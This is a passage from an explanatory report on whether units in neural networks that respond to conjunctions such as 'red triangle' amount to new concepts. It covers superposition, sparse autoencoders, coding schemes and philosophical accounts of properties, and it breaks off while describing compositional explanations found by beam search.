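# Do Conjunctive Features in Neural Networks Name New Concepts?

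## Units, features and the red triangle example

A conjunctive feature is a combination of two or more properties, such as "red" and "triangle", that some part of an artificial neural network responds to when they occur together. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, often find such combinations. A common method is to run many inputs through a network, look at the ones that activate a particular part, and describe what they share. If they are all red triangles, one researcher may write that the part responds to red triangles. Another may write that the network has a concept of red triangles, which is a much stronger claim, though both may be based on the same inputs.

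### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network is a calculation done in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A *neuron* is one entry in such a list. It multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's *activation*.

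All the activations in a layer form a vector, a point in an *activation space* with one dimension per neuron. A *direction* in that space is a fixed weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another. How far an activation vector extends along a direction is a single number, like the activation of a neuron. Each neuron is itself a direction, with all the weight on that neuron.

Neurons differ from other directions because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that this singles out the neuron axes and may encourage features to line up with them. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input, have no such function. One could scramble their axes, undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and get an identical model, so there is no reason to expect any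 single axis to mean much. Researchers spent several years looking for features in directions other than neurons, but neurons are still candidates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each position in a text separately) give as sparse a set of features as the specialised tool that had largely replaced them.

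In this report, a *unit* is anything in a network that gets a single reading: a neuron, a direction, or an entry in the output of a specialised tool described below. A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent. For example, red is a feature, and a neuron that responds to red is a unit.

Definitions of "feature" vary more in the literature. Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, roughly a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron, but warned against getting attached to it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use the word for the directions themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts and causally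 affects the presence or expression of a concept. It defines a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. So "the network has a red-triangle feature" can be a statement about pictures or about the network's internals, depending on who wrote it.

Most of this work assumes that features combine by addition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature has a direction, and the activation vector for a red triangle is the direction for red plus the direction for triangle, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. Two years later, one of its authors, Chris Olah, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had conflated the idea that a feature is a single direction with the idea that features combine by addition and grow by scaling. Olah now thinks that addition and scaling are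 more fundamental, and that a feature could have several dimensions. Days of the week might be such a feature, if the vector for "midnight on Tuesday" is between those for Tuesday and Wednesday. Addition works surprisingly well in some cases. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes an image model whose vector for an elephant plus its vector for a pink ball is close to its vector for a picture of both.

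### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is *polysemantic* when it responds to several features that seem unrelated. Bricken and colleagues mention one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

How polysemantic a network looks clearly depends on how broad a label one accepts for a neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours that also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found one main job for about 90% of neuron "poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative activations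 separately. For the much older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70% for a random sample of 500 neurons, where Cammarata's 2023 attempt had made sense of only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's essay sets too loose a standard for a single meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, likes the work but notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

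*Superposition* is one proposed cause of polysemanticity. A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions nearly at right angles to each other. This causes interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active. If features are *sparse*, meaning each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom active together, and a function such as ReLU can remove the small false signals.

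Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a toy network. The network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and is trained to rebuild x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of weights and b an offset. With five features and two dimensions, it kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When the features were sparse, it also stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

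People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, but the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives good reasons to distinguish them. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it occurs. For example, one natural way for a small network to multiply x by y is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. This involves two quantities and two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. Some neurons will still look polysemantic to anyone who varies one input at a time, because they fire for a large x and also for a large y, but their natural feature may be x + y.

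Bricken and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which one on-off neuron helps predict the next word. There are four equally common features, which never occur together, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models.

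### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that are not neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The most familiar tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and produces a list of numbers f, usually much longer than x and mostly zeros:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

Its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

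x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here E is a table of weights, b and e are offsets, and each d is a direction of length one. Training sets all of them. The directions together form the *dictionary*, and each entry is a *latent*. The number f₁ is the first latent's activation on this input, and d₁ is its direction. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, using activations from 8 billion data points.

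Training looks for the values that make this loss small, on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for fewer active latents. The sum of the activations stands in for a count of the active latents, because a count changes in jumps and so gives no useful signal to a training method that works by small adjustments. Every direction must have length one because otherwise, as Barez and colleagues describe, the SAE could shrink every f, lengthen every d to match, and lower the penalty without being any sparser.

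This loss does not depend on what the original network later does with x. Bricken and colleagues point this out and use those later effects as a check, since they played no part in training. The loss also has no preference for splitting a coloured shape into a colour and a shape, and the sparsity penalty can even favour latents for whole pairs. Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although they thought finding similar features in different models was some evidence that the features are real.

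### Five colours and three shapes

Suppose a network sees one coloured shape at a time. There are five colours (red, green, blue, black and white) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), so there are fifteen possible stimuli. In *Local vs. distributed coding* (1989), the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described several schemes a layer of on-off neurons could use to encode which stimulus is present. Olah (2023) revisited them in *Distributed Representations* to clarify what people mean by "distributed". The schemes differ in how much a neuron in the next layer can pick out with a linear function, that is, by taking a weighted sum and checking whether it exceeds a threshold.

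The most literal scheme has one neuron per colour-shape pair, so 5 × 3 = 15 neurons, with one on at a time. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter with the same title as Olah's note, call any scheme with one computing element per entity a local representation. The pair code needs many neurons but is very flexible, because a later neuron can select any set of stimuli by giving its members weight 1 and everything else weight 0, with a threshold of one half. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.

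A cheaper scheme has one neuron per colour and one per shape. That takes 5 + 3 = 8 neurons, with two on at a time. From this parts code a later neuron can read off "red" with a single weight. It can get "red triangle" too, with weight 1 on red, weight 1 on triangle and a threshold of 1.5: a red triangle scores 2, a red square or a blue triangle scores 1, and a blue square scores 0. It cannot get Olah's odd set. The scores for a black circle and a white triangle, added together, contain the weights for black, white, circle and triangle. So do the scores for a black triangle and a white circle. The two totals are equal, and no threshold can have both members of one pair above it and both members of the other below. (Two objects in view at once cause further trouble, since a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a blue circle beside a red square.)

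A dense code gives each stimulus an arbitrary pattern across the neurons, like a binary serial number. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, enough for fifteen stimuli. A later neuron can still pick out any one stimulus by putting weight +1 on each neuron that is on in that stimulus's pattern and −1 on each that is off. Only the exact pattern reaches the top score, so the later neuron needs a threshold as well as the weighted sum. But it may be unable to pick out a colour. Suppose red circle is 0011, red square is 1100, blue circle is 0101 and blue square is 1010. Each colour's two patterns together use every neuron once, so any weighted sum gives the two reds the same total as the two blues, and no threshold can separate red from blue. Olah concludes that a linear function cannot select most colours or shapes from such a code. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes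 superposition that a linear decoder can undo from superposition that needs a non-linear decoder, and the dense code is of the second kind.

Olah argues against ranking these codes from least to most distributed, because the parts code and the dense code save neurons in different, competing ways. The parts code uses *composition*, in which features combine freely, while the dense code uses *superposition*, and its features are whole pairs, as in the fifteen-neuron code. The 2ᵐ patterns of m on-off neurons can represent either m features that occur in any combination or up to 2ᵐ features that never occur together. A code can mix composition and superposition when combinations are limited. In one of Thorpe's codes, two neurons firing together stand for green and another two for square, so colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes. Directions are the sensible units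 in that code, even though each neuron has some meaning.

For conjunctions, Olah's most important observation about the pair code concerns *linear probes*, which are linear functions that a researcher fits to a layer's activations to find out whether some property can be read from them. A probe for "red" would work perfectly on the pair code by adding up the red-circle, red-square and red-triangle neurons. Because the probe does this addition and the network does not, the probe's success doesn't show that the network has a "red" feature, and Olah writes that it does not seem right to say that it has one.

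A probe for "red triangle" fitted to the parts code will also classify every stimulus correctly, with the weights and threshold given above. The parts code has no neuron for "red triangle", but it does have a direction, the sum of red and triangle, along which red triangles score higher than any other stimulus. A researcher who found that direction could reasonably label it "red triangle".

The probe's success on the parts code depends on the threshold, though. Suppose all fifteen stimuli are equally common and the probe has to output 1 for a red triangle and 0 for everything else, without a threshold. On the parts code, the least-squares fit gives 7/15 for a red triangle, 4/15 for other red shapes, 2/15 for other triangles and −1/15 for the rest. On the pair code, the probe would be exactly right. With the threshold, a probe for "red triangle" gets a perfect score on the pair code, the parts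 code and the dense code, but only the pair code has a neuron for it.

### Three claims about a red triangle unit

Say a researcher finds a unit that is strongly active on red triangles. This finding could support at least three claims, and papers do not always make clear which one is meant.

The *description claim* is that the phrase "A and B" is a good description of when the unit responds. An example is "This latent is active on red triangles and close to zero on everything else in the test set."

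The *variable claim* is that the network itself computes with A-and-B as one variable. An example is the claim that the later layers that produce the answer "warning sign" use a single red-triangle value, not separate values for colour and shape.

The *concept claim* is that the network has a concept that is more than the phrase "A and B". For example, someone making this claim might say that a full list of the network's concepts needs an entry for red triangles in addition to the entries for red and for triangle.

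## What a name for a conjunction commits its user to

The description, variable and concept claims can all contain the words "red triangle", but different things have to exist for each to be true. The description claim requires red triangles and a unit that responds to them. The concept claim seems to require something more, belonging to the network, that a phrase built from "red" and "triangle" leaves out. Philosophers have long argued about when using a word commits its user to something extra like this.

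### Quine's criterion

A speaker's *ontological commitments* are the things that must exist if what the speaker says is true. The best-known rule for finding them comes from Quine's *On What There Is* (1948).

Quine first rejects the idea that a meaningful word must stand for something. "Pegasus does not exist" is meaningful and true, so the name "Pegasus" cannot need a winged horse to refer to. Following Bertrand Russell, Quine swaps the name for a description, "the winged horse that Bellerophon captured", and then turns the whole sentence into one about things in general: either nothing is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured, or more than one thing is. No part of the new sentence even looks like a name for Pegasus. (Where no description comes to mind, an invented verb will do, as in "the thing that pegasizes".)

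That leaves words such as "something" and "nothing", which logicians write with *bound variables*. For example, ∃x (x is red) means that there is something, x, that is red. These variables are part of the grammar, unlike the variables in a network's computation that the variable claim is about. Quine's slogan is "To be is, purely and simply, to be the value of a variable." He holds that speakers commit themselves to things existing only through bound variables, and that the things they commit to are whatever those variables must range over for their statements to be true.

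By this rule, using a predicate such as "white" doesn't by itself commit anyone to anything. For "Some dogs are white" to be true, there must be a white dog, but there needn't be such things as whiteness or doghood. In "Some zoological species are cross-fertile", however, "some" ranges over species, so a biologist who asserts it accepts that there are species, at least until someone finds a way to restate it without them. Quine also imagines an opponent, McX, who concludes that red houses, roses and sunsets have redness in common. Quine answers that one can treat their all being red as a basic fact, and that an entity called "redness" would explain nothing further.

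"Red triangle" works the same way. Write R for red and T for triangular. "There is a red triangle" becomes

∃x (Rx ∧ Tx)

where ∧ means "and", and x ranges over shapes. The formula is more exact than the words "red and triangle". A red circle next to a blue triangle satisfies ∃x Rx ∧ ∃x Tx, which needs a red thing and a triangle but not one thing that is both. Repeating the x inside a single ∃ is enough to tie the colour to the shape, and no third entity has to do the tying. If a researcher now invents a one-word predicate, "redtri", and defines it as Rx ∧ Tx, then "There is a redtri" is still only about shapes.

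Quine adds that the rule only shows what someone's statements require. To decide whether to accept the statements, he recommends the standard people use for scientific theories, which favors the simplest scheme that fits everything they have to account for. Something we could perhaps do without may be worth accepting because it makes the scheme simpler. For example, irrational numbers simplify the laws of arithmetic, and physical objects simplify the account of experience by letting us attribute many scattered sensations to one object.

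### A paraphrase test for new names

The species example suggests that we can test "redtri" by replacing it with "red and triangular" in each claim that uses it, then checking whether the claim is still true and still explains what it did before. If every claim passes, the name is an abbreviation. It may save researchers time, but their using it doesn't mean the network has acquired a new concept.

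In the red triangle example, "The unit is active on redtris and on nothing else in the test set" and "Redtris are rarer than green triangles in the training data" both keep their meaning if you replace "redtris" with "red triangles."

"The later layers use redtri to produce the answer 'warning sign'" is harder to paraphrase. The replacement, "The later layers use whether the shape is red and triangular", is true whether they read colour and shape from two separate units or read one unit that responds to the combination. Suppose the network has all three units, and "warning sign" disappears when a researcher switches off only the red-triangle unit. An explanation that mentions only the colour and shape units cannot account for this. We have to say that there is a single unit between the parts and the answer, which commits us, in Quine's sense, to the existence of that unit. But the commitment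 is to a unit in the network, and "red and triangular" may still be a good description of what it responds to.

The paraphrase can fail in a more basic way. Imagine the unit also responds to a black-and-white drawing of a warning sign, but not to a slice of watermelon, which is red and triangular. Substituting "red and triangular" for the unit's name then turns true claims about the unit into false ones. "Warning sign" would probably be a better name, which is not short for "red and triangular".

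The test is limited to the claims people have made so far, so a name that looks like an abbreviation today might not after the next experiment. It also depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. Someone who wants to repair the network may need a name that someone who only wants to predict the unit's activation could drop.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, makes a more general objection to relying on paraphrase. Sentences such as "Humility is a virtue" seem to be about a property. Even if each of them has a paraphrase that avoids the property, paraphrasing sentence by sentence gets in the way of a systematic account of meaning. "Redtri" is easier to paraphrase, because we can replace it with its definition by the same rule in every sentence. But applying that rule to "Redtri is the network's most useful concept" gives "Red and triangular is the network's most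 useful concept", which still appears to be about a concept.

### Armstrong on "and", "or" and "not"

Quine's approach makes properties look optional. Another possibility is that only some predicates stand for real properties, in which case it matters whether compound predicates do. In *Universals*, Armstrong (1989) approaches this question by examining what it means for two things to be the same. Two copies of "the" on a page, for example, are the same word. Realists take this to be strict identity, meaning that one thing, a *universal*, is present in both copies. Nominalists think the copies are the same only in a looser sense, for example because they belong to one class. Armstrong is a realist and classifies Quine as an extreme nominalist.

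But Armstrong does not believe in a universal for every predicate. As Lewis describes the theory, there are just enough universals to ground the objective resemblances and causal powers of things. "Golden and round" can stand for a universal, but "not golden" and "golden or wooden" cannot.

This makes sense if things that share a universal literally have something in common. A gold ring and a wooden spoon are both golden-or-wooden, but that doesn't make them alike, since one is golden and the other is wooden. Nor do a cloud and a shoe have anything in common just because neither is golden. Two round gold coins, however, share both their material and their shape. The same pattern holds for causal powers, since being golden-or-wooden adds nothing to what the ring does because it is golden.

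One problem with conjunctive universals is that they are redundant. If golden and round are already on the list of universals, we can describe every round gold coin without adding golden-and-round. Lewis reports that Armstrong accepts conjunctive universals anyway, because the world might be infinitely complex. If every property consisted of further properties, with no simple ones at the bottom, a ban on redundant universals might leave too few to describe the world. The redundancy is also mild, because golden-and-round consists of golden and round and is not distinct from them.

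This supports the view that a network has a new concept of red triangles less than it seems to. A trained network has a finite number of weights and units, so the worry about infinite complexity does not apply to its computation, though it may apply to colours and shapes. And if red-and-triangular is not distinct from the properties red and triangular, one can believe that it is real and still deny that it is an addition to them.

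The best reply to Armstrong, at least for neural networks, is that "or" and "not" are no worse than "and". The neuron that detects red triangles from the parts code will fire for anything red or triangular if its threshold drops from 1.5 to 0.5. With a weight of −1 on red, no other input and a threshold of −0.5, it fires for anything that is not red. A red circle and a blue triangle may have nothing relevant in common as pictures, but they put the "or" neuron into the same state, with the same effects on later layers.

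Philosophers of mind distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers, who use "feature" for both, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Armstrong's argument is about the things represented, so it gives no reason to deny that an "or" neuron is a single vehicle. For the same reason, his acceptance of conjunctive universals gives no reason to think that a network has a single vehicle for red triangles.

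### Lewis on abundant and natural properties

Lewis recognizes two kinds of property, so he does not have to choose between many properties and few. In the *abundant* sense, a property is any class of things, including merely possible things. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, actual and possible. There is also a property of being a red triangle, and another of being either a red triangle or something that belongs to Fred. Lewis says that abundant properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Any two things share infinitely many of them, however alike or unlike the things are, so abundant properties do not explain resemblance.

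A small minority of properties are *natural*. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Having unit charge is perfectly natural, while being metallic may be only fairly natural, because metallic things have a family of related universals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis finds abundant properties inadequate for tasks such as giving accounts of laws, causation and mental content.

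So there is such a property as being a red triangle, but knowing this is of little use. It is more useful to ask how natural the property is, but the signs of naturalness conflict. Red triangles resemble each other more closely than red things in general do, which suggests that the conjunction is more natural than "red", but its definition is longer, which suggests that it is less natural. Lewis counts a property as less natural when its definition needs an extra "or", but does not say the same about "and".

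Lewis also warns about how we count causes. When a struck glass breaks, the stresses frozen into the glass are a cause of the breaking. The glass's fragility is not a further cause, because it is too disjunctive and depends too much on things outside the glass. A similar caution seems sensible for redtri. If the red unit and the triangle unit each add a fixed amount to the score for "warning sign", and together account for all of it, then being a redtri is not a third cause.

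Some philosophers reject Lewis's division of labour. Carmichael, in *Immanence in Abundance*, argues that universals can be abundant and still be present in the things that have them, which Lewis considers absurd. On this view, the presence of a universal in every red triangle would not distinguish that universal from the junk properties. A bigger difficulty for interpretability is that Lewis does not say how to measure naturalness, and allows that a nominalist may take it as a basic notion. Two researchers who disagree about how closely red triangles resemble each other have no obvious experiment to settle the question. They can at least test the causal part by measuring how a unit's activation affects the rest of the network.

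### Goodman's grue

All of this assumes that "red triangle" is compound and "red" is simple. Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), showed that such judgements depend on the vocabulary one starts from. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after t will be blue.

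Goodman answers the objection that "grue" is an artificial compound with a date in it by introducing a second word, "bleen". A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for that person "green" is the artificial compound that mentions a date.

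Thorpe's codes for coloured shapes have the same symmetry. Red is basic in the parts code, where a red triangle is a conjunction, but in the pair code the red triangle is basic and red is the disjunction "red circle, red square or red triangle". Someone who applied the paraphrase test starting from the pair neurons would conclude that "red" is the abbreviation. Armstrong's preference for "and" over "or" doesn't break the symmetry, because someone with the pair vocabulary could use it to reject red and keep the red triangle. We therefore can't tell whether the network has a new concept just from whether a name is compound.

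Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. He held that people are right to make predictions with "green" because they have often done so in the past, but not with "grue". This does not help much with a network, because "red" and "triangle" are entrenched in English and the question is what is basic for the network.

Lewis has a better reply, that green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not. He thinks that nobody can interpret thoughts without relying on differences of this kind. His example is *quaddition*, an operation borrowed from Saul Kripke that gives the same results as addition for small numbers and gives 5 once any of the numbers passes a certain bound. Everything a person has said or done so far may fit both operations, but it is reasonable to interpret the person as intending to add, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Researchers who label units make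 the same kind of judgement. Any finite set of activations that fits "red triangle" also fits "red triangle, or blue circle in a picture that nobody has tested yet", and researchers rightly ignore the second label.

A further reply to Goodman is that researchers can check which quantities a network's later layers respond to. If a later neuron takes its input only from a red neuron, then red is basic for that neuron, whatever words the researcher prefers. A follower of Goodman could still point to word embeddings, where the choice of axes, and so of basic quantities, makes no difference to the model. The reply is stronger for layers of neurons, whose axes are not interchangeable in this way.

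### Fodor on assembling concepts

Even if red and triangle are basic for a network, combining them may not give it any new expressive power. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued this about minds in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He assumed that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and confirming that hypothesis from examples. To learn "redtri", a learner has to confirm something like "a thing is a redtri if and only if it is red and triangular". A learner who can think this already has "red", "triangular" and "and", so it can already think everything that "redtri" would let it think.

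It is harder to explain how people could learn simple concepts by testing hypotheses. The hypothesis for "red" would be that a thing is red if and only if it is red, which nobody could consider without already having the concept. Fodor concluded that simple concepts must be innate, not learned. Since he also thought that few everyday words have proper definitions, his view implied that a startling number of concepts are innate.

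Things can be both red and triangular, only red, only triangular, or neither. With "and", "or" and "not", the words "red" and "triangular" can pick out any selection of these four groups, which gives 2⁴ = 16 conditions, including the one that everything meets and the one that nothing meets. "Redtri", meaning "red and triangular", is already among the 16, so adding it leaves the total unchanged. Adding "striped", which can't be defined in terms of "red" and "triangular", gives eight groups and 2⁸ = 256 conditions.

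Fodor's critics have mostly disputed his conclusion about innateness. Susan Carey, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), argues that children acquire number concepts that they could not express before. They first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds, slowly work out what the first few words mean, and then realise that each word stands for one more than the word before it. Defenders of Fodor reply that a child who realises this must already be able to think "one more". Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, in *Learning Matters* (2011), reject the premise that concept learning is always hypothesis testing. On their account, a person can get a concept of an unfamiliar animal by storing what it looks like and assuming that its kind has some hidden nature. The stored information links a new mental symbol to the animal, without the person having to state a hypothesis that contains the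 concept.

Artificial networks give this second criticism some support. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce errors, and no step requires a hypothesis about red and triangular things. But the criticism matters mainly for simple concepts. The condition "red and triangular" was already one of the 16, regardless of how a network acquires a unit for red triangles.

The count assumes that "and", "or" and "not" are freely available, which is not true of a single neuron. A neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can pick out only 14 of the 16 conditions from a red unit and a triangle unit. It cannot compute "red or triangular but not both" or "both or neither". If it also receives input from a red-triangle unit, it can compute all 16. For example, it can compute "red or triangular but not both" with weights of 1 on red, 1 on triangle and −2 on red triangle, and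 a threshold of 0.5. A red square and a blue triangle each score 1, while a blue square scores 0 and a red triangle scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Fodor could fairly answer that the network could have computed this anyway with an extra layer, but the conjunctive unit still increases the number of conditions the next neuron can compute by itself.

Anyone who calls a concept "new" should explain what it adds. An exact conjunction of red and triangle is never new in the sense of letting the network draw a distinction that no combination of its existing concepts draws. It can easily be new in a weaker sense, which is that the network now has the combination available as a single quantity. Definitions in mathematics are new in this weaker sense, since they can make proofs much shorter but do not let anyone prove more about the old terms. A unit can also begin as a conjunction and drift away from it, and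 experiments on how people combine concepts suggest that combined concepts in people may drift too. In the imaginary case of the watermelon and the black-and-white warning sign, the unit has drifted this way, and the network does draw a distinction that no combination of red and triangular draws.

### Are features real?

Interpretability researchers usually talk as if features were there to discover, and some philosophers of machine learning defend this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists have to posit to explain what they see. They also insist that a good explanation of a network mentions only real things. They give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation goes from cause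 to effect step by step, but it is a bad one because the aether doesn't exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support realism with a version of the *no miracles argument* from the philosophy of science. According to this argument, the success of scientific theories at predicting new results would be a miracle unless the theories were roughly true and the things they mention existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it first to networks, which are so good at predicting new data that their internal representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at each layer, and those activations meet the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's conditions for representation, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were not close to what the network does. They conclude that "we ought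 to be realists about features, as variables of computation".

The argument is plausible for features in general, but accurate prediction alone is not a selective enough test for conjunctions. If we add "redtri", defined as red and triangle, to an accurate explanation that already includes both, the longer explanation predicts exactly the same activations, so its success is no evidence that redtri is a further variable. Only an experiment that changes redtri separately from red and triangle could show that it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for such interventions, and admit that the statistical tests people use in practice may be much too weak. They also point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, so finding a latent for red triangles is not neutral evidence.

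Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of features. One of their examples is *feature splitting*, in which sparse autoencoders find fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones depending on the experimenter's choices. Researchers often treat this as a defect that hides the right set of features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any of these as the only real level. A neuron's firing is a single activity at one level and the opening and closing of ion channels at a lower one. They would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different divisions to suit different purposes.

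This view is more relaxed than that of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think that each network has a unique ideal explanation. But they also say that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and goals, so the two views are closer than they look. The relaxed view still rules out some labels. If switching off the red-triangle unit changes nothing, then a division of the network that gives the unit an important role is wrong for anyone who wants to control the output.

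Even if features are real, researchers still have to identify which feature a given unit represents, and philosophers have been quite sceptical about their attempts. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that the usual methods identify concepts from sets of examples, and that a set of examples fits more than one concept. A network that seems to detect aeroplanes, for example, may be detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Räz traces this problem to Quine's later work on reference. Automatic labelling is also limited to choosing the best label from a fixed list, which may not include the right one. Räz suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses, and using synthetic images in which the researcher controls the intermediate features. Such images should help with red triangles, because coloured shapes are easy to draw, but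 this approach is much harder to use with a unit for something like sarcasm about politicians.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben thinks the evidence for single units mostly fails these conditions. In one well-known project, researchers matched units in image models to labelled regions of pictures, and counted a unit as a detector even if the overlap was only 4%. They linked as many as 37 units in one model to "airplane". In the follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. These results are evidence against a single aeroplane unit, but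 they are compatible with an aeroplane concept that many units share. Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts.

### What the three claims require

The description claim requires the least, only that there be a unit and red triangles that activate it. Someone who makes this claim can agree with Quine that there is no such thing as redness, and need not believe that the network uses the unit's activation. They do have to assume that "red" and "triangular" are sensible words to generalise with, since the claim is meant to hold for more than the pictures in the test set.

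The variable claim also requires the network to contain one quantity that depends on colour and shape together and that later layers use. Changing that quantity while holding the separate values for colour and shape fixed should therefore change the output. The quantity could be a single neuron or a direction in activation space. Anyone who makes this claim must be a realist about variables in the computation, but can remain neutral on Armstrong's universals and accept that "red and triangular" describes the content completely.

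The concept claim requires a way to decide what counts as a separate concept. It also requires something that the phrase fails to capture, which could be a different set of instances, as in the watermelon case, or connections to other concepts, such as a link from warning signs to danger. Räz treats such connections as part of a concept's meaning, so two concepts can cover the same pictures and still differ. On Freiesleben's conditions, the network must also use the concept, and an activation pattern alone cannot show that it does.

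It may not be possible to count concepts one at a time. Räz gives the example of colour words. In languages with more colour terms, the extra words also shift the boundaries of the other colours. If a network's concepts behave like this, a new entry for red triangles could change what the entries for red and triangle cover, and "red and triangular" would then no longer mean quite what it did before.

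## How a unit gets a compound label, and when a simpler one fits

Labels such as "red triangle" usually come from a search. A researcher or a program searches a list of words for those that best match the unit's activations on a set of inputs. The search may return a compound label because the unit responds to a combination, because the list lacks a better word, or because the scoring rule favors longer labels.

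### Network dissection

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced *network dissection*, which automated this search for image models. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) applied it to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that recognises types of scene. Each of the layer's 512 units computes the same function at every position in a picture, so its activations form a coarse map, which the method enlarges to the size of the picture. Annotations mark which pixels in each picture belong to which of 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

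The method sets a threshold for each unit so that its activation exceeds the threshold at only 0.5% of all the pixels in the dataset. Those pixels are the unit's *mask*. To compare a mask with a concept, the method computes their *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either)

The IoU is 1 if the two cover exactly the same pixels and 0 if they share none. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU.

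These scores are usually low. In Mu and Andreas's network, the best single concept had an average IoU of 0.059. If a mask and a concept cover the same number of pixels, this means that they share about 11% of them. That is still well above chance, because two random masks of 0.5% each would have an IoU of about 0.0025. (The 4% overlap that was enough to make a unit an "airplane" detector in Freiesleben's example was an IoU of 0.04.)

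### Searching over AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas thought a single word was often too crude a label, so they let the search combine words with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many combinations to try them all. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) estimate that a full search in this setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Mu and Andreas instead used *beam search*, which keeps a short list of the best formulas found so far. It starts with the ten highest-scoring single words. It then joins each formula on the list to every other word, using each of three operators (AND, OR and AND NOT), and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum number of words. With ten formulas, three operators and 1,105 words, each step scores about 33,000 candidates.

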